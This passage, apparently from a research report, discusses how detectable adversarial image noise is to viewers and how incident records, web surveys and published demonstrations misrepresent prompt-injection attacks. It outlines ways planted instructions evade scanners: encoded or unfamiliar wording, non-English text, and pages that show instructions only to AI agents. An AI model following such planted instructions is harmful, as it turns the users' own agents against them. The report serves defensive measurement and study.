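A change that most individuals miss can still attract attention in a large audience. The earlier estimate of D for viewers who rarely suspect anything was 1.4% at 8/255 and 11% at 16/255. At those rates, there would be about an even chance of at least one flag among 50 viewers at 8/255, or among six at 16/255.

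But a single complaint would be weak evidence that a picture had been altered. The estimate allowed one false alarm per thousand clean pictures, so a clean picture seen by a thousand people would have a 63% chance of at least one flag. A platform would have to compare complaint counts, which would average about 14 per thousand viewers for the picture altered at 8/255 and one per thousand for a clean picture. Real viewers would probably complain less often, because people scrolling past a picture rarely examine it as closely as the estimate assumes.

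An attack that nobody notices at first can still leave evidence for people to find later, especially if it uses recognisable words. Nikkei Asia reporters found hidden text in papers that were already public, and the web surveys found instructions long after someone had planted them. Of the pages that Khodayari and colleagues could recover from a year earlier, 66% already contained planted instructions.

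### What incident records leave out

People are less likely to report a well-hidden attack. Suppose they report one in ten attacks that use visible text and one in a thousand that use faint image noise. If both kinds were equally common, the records would contain 100 text attacks for every noise attack. The actual reporting rates are unknown, so we can't infer how common each kind is from incident counts.

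Searches for planted text have a different bias. A program can find white text as easily as black text, so hiding an instruction from readers doesn't hide it from the program. The program is more likely to miss instructions that use unfamiliar wording, are encoded or are in languages other than English. A site can also show an instruction only to AI agents and send everyone else, including the archive's crawler, a harmless page. Google's search for planted text also left out most social media, where people have seen prompt injections.

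Demonstrations have the opposite problem, because publication is usually part of their purpose. Chaikin and Sahib reported the Comet weakness to Perplexity on 1 October 2025 and described it publicly on 21 October. A criminal who found the same weakness would have had good reason to keep it secret. Published cases are therefore better evidence of what researchers chose to test than of what criminals prefer.

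The organisations that publish these reports have commercial interests. Brave, where Chaikin and Sahib work, makes a browser that competes with Comet, and Palo Alto Networks sells protection against the attacks that Unit 42 describes. This can affect which products they examine and how serious they make a threat sound, but it doesn't make their findings wrong.

Better evidence would have to come from companies that operate AI systems, because they hold the images and recordings that users and agents submit. Apruzzese and colleagues could study the phishing pages only because a security company shared its data. A comparable study of aligned models would need to check stored images for adversarial noise and determine whether the altered images had changed the model's behavior.
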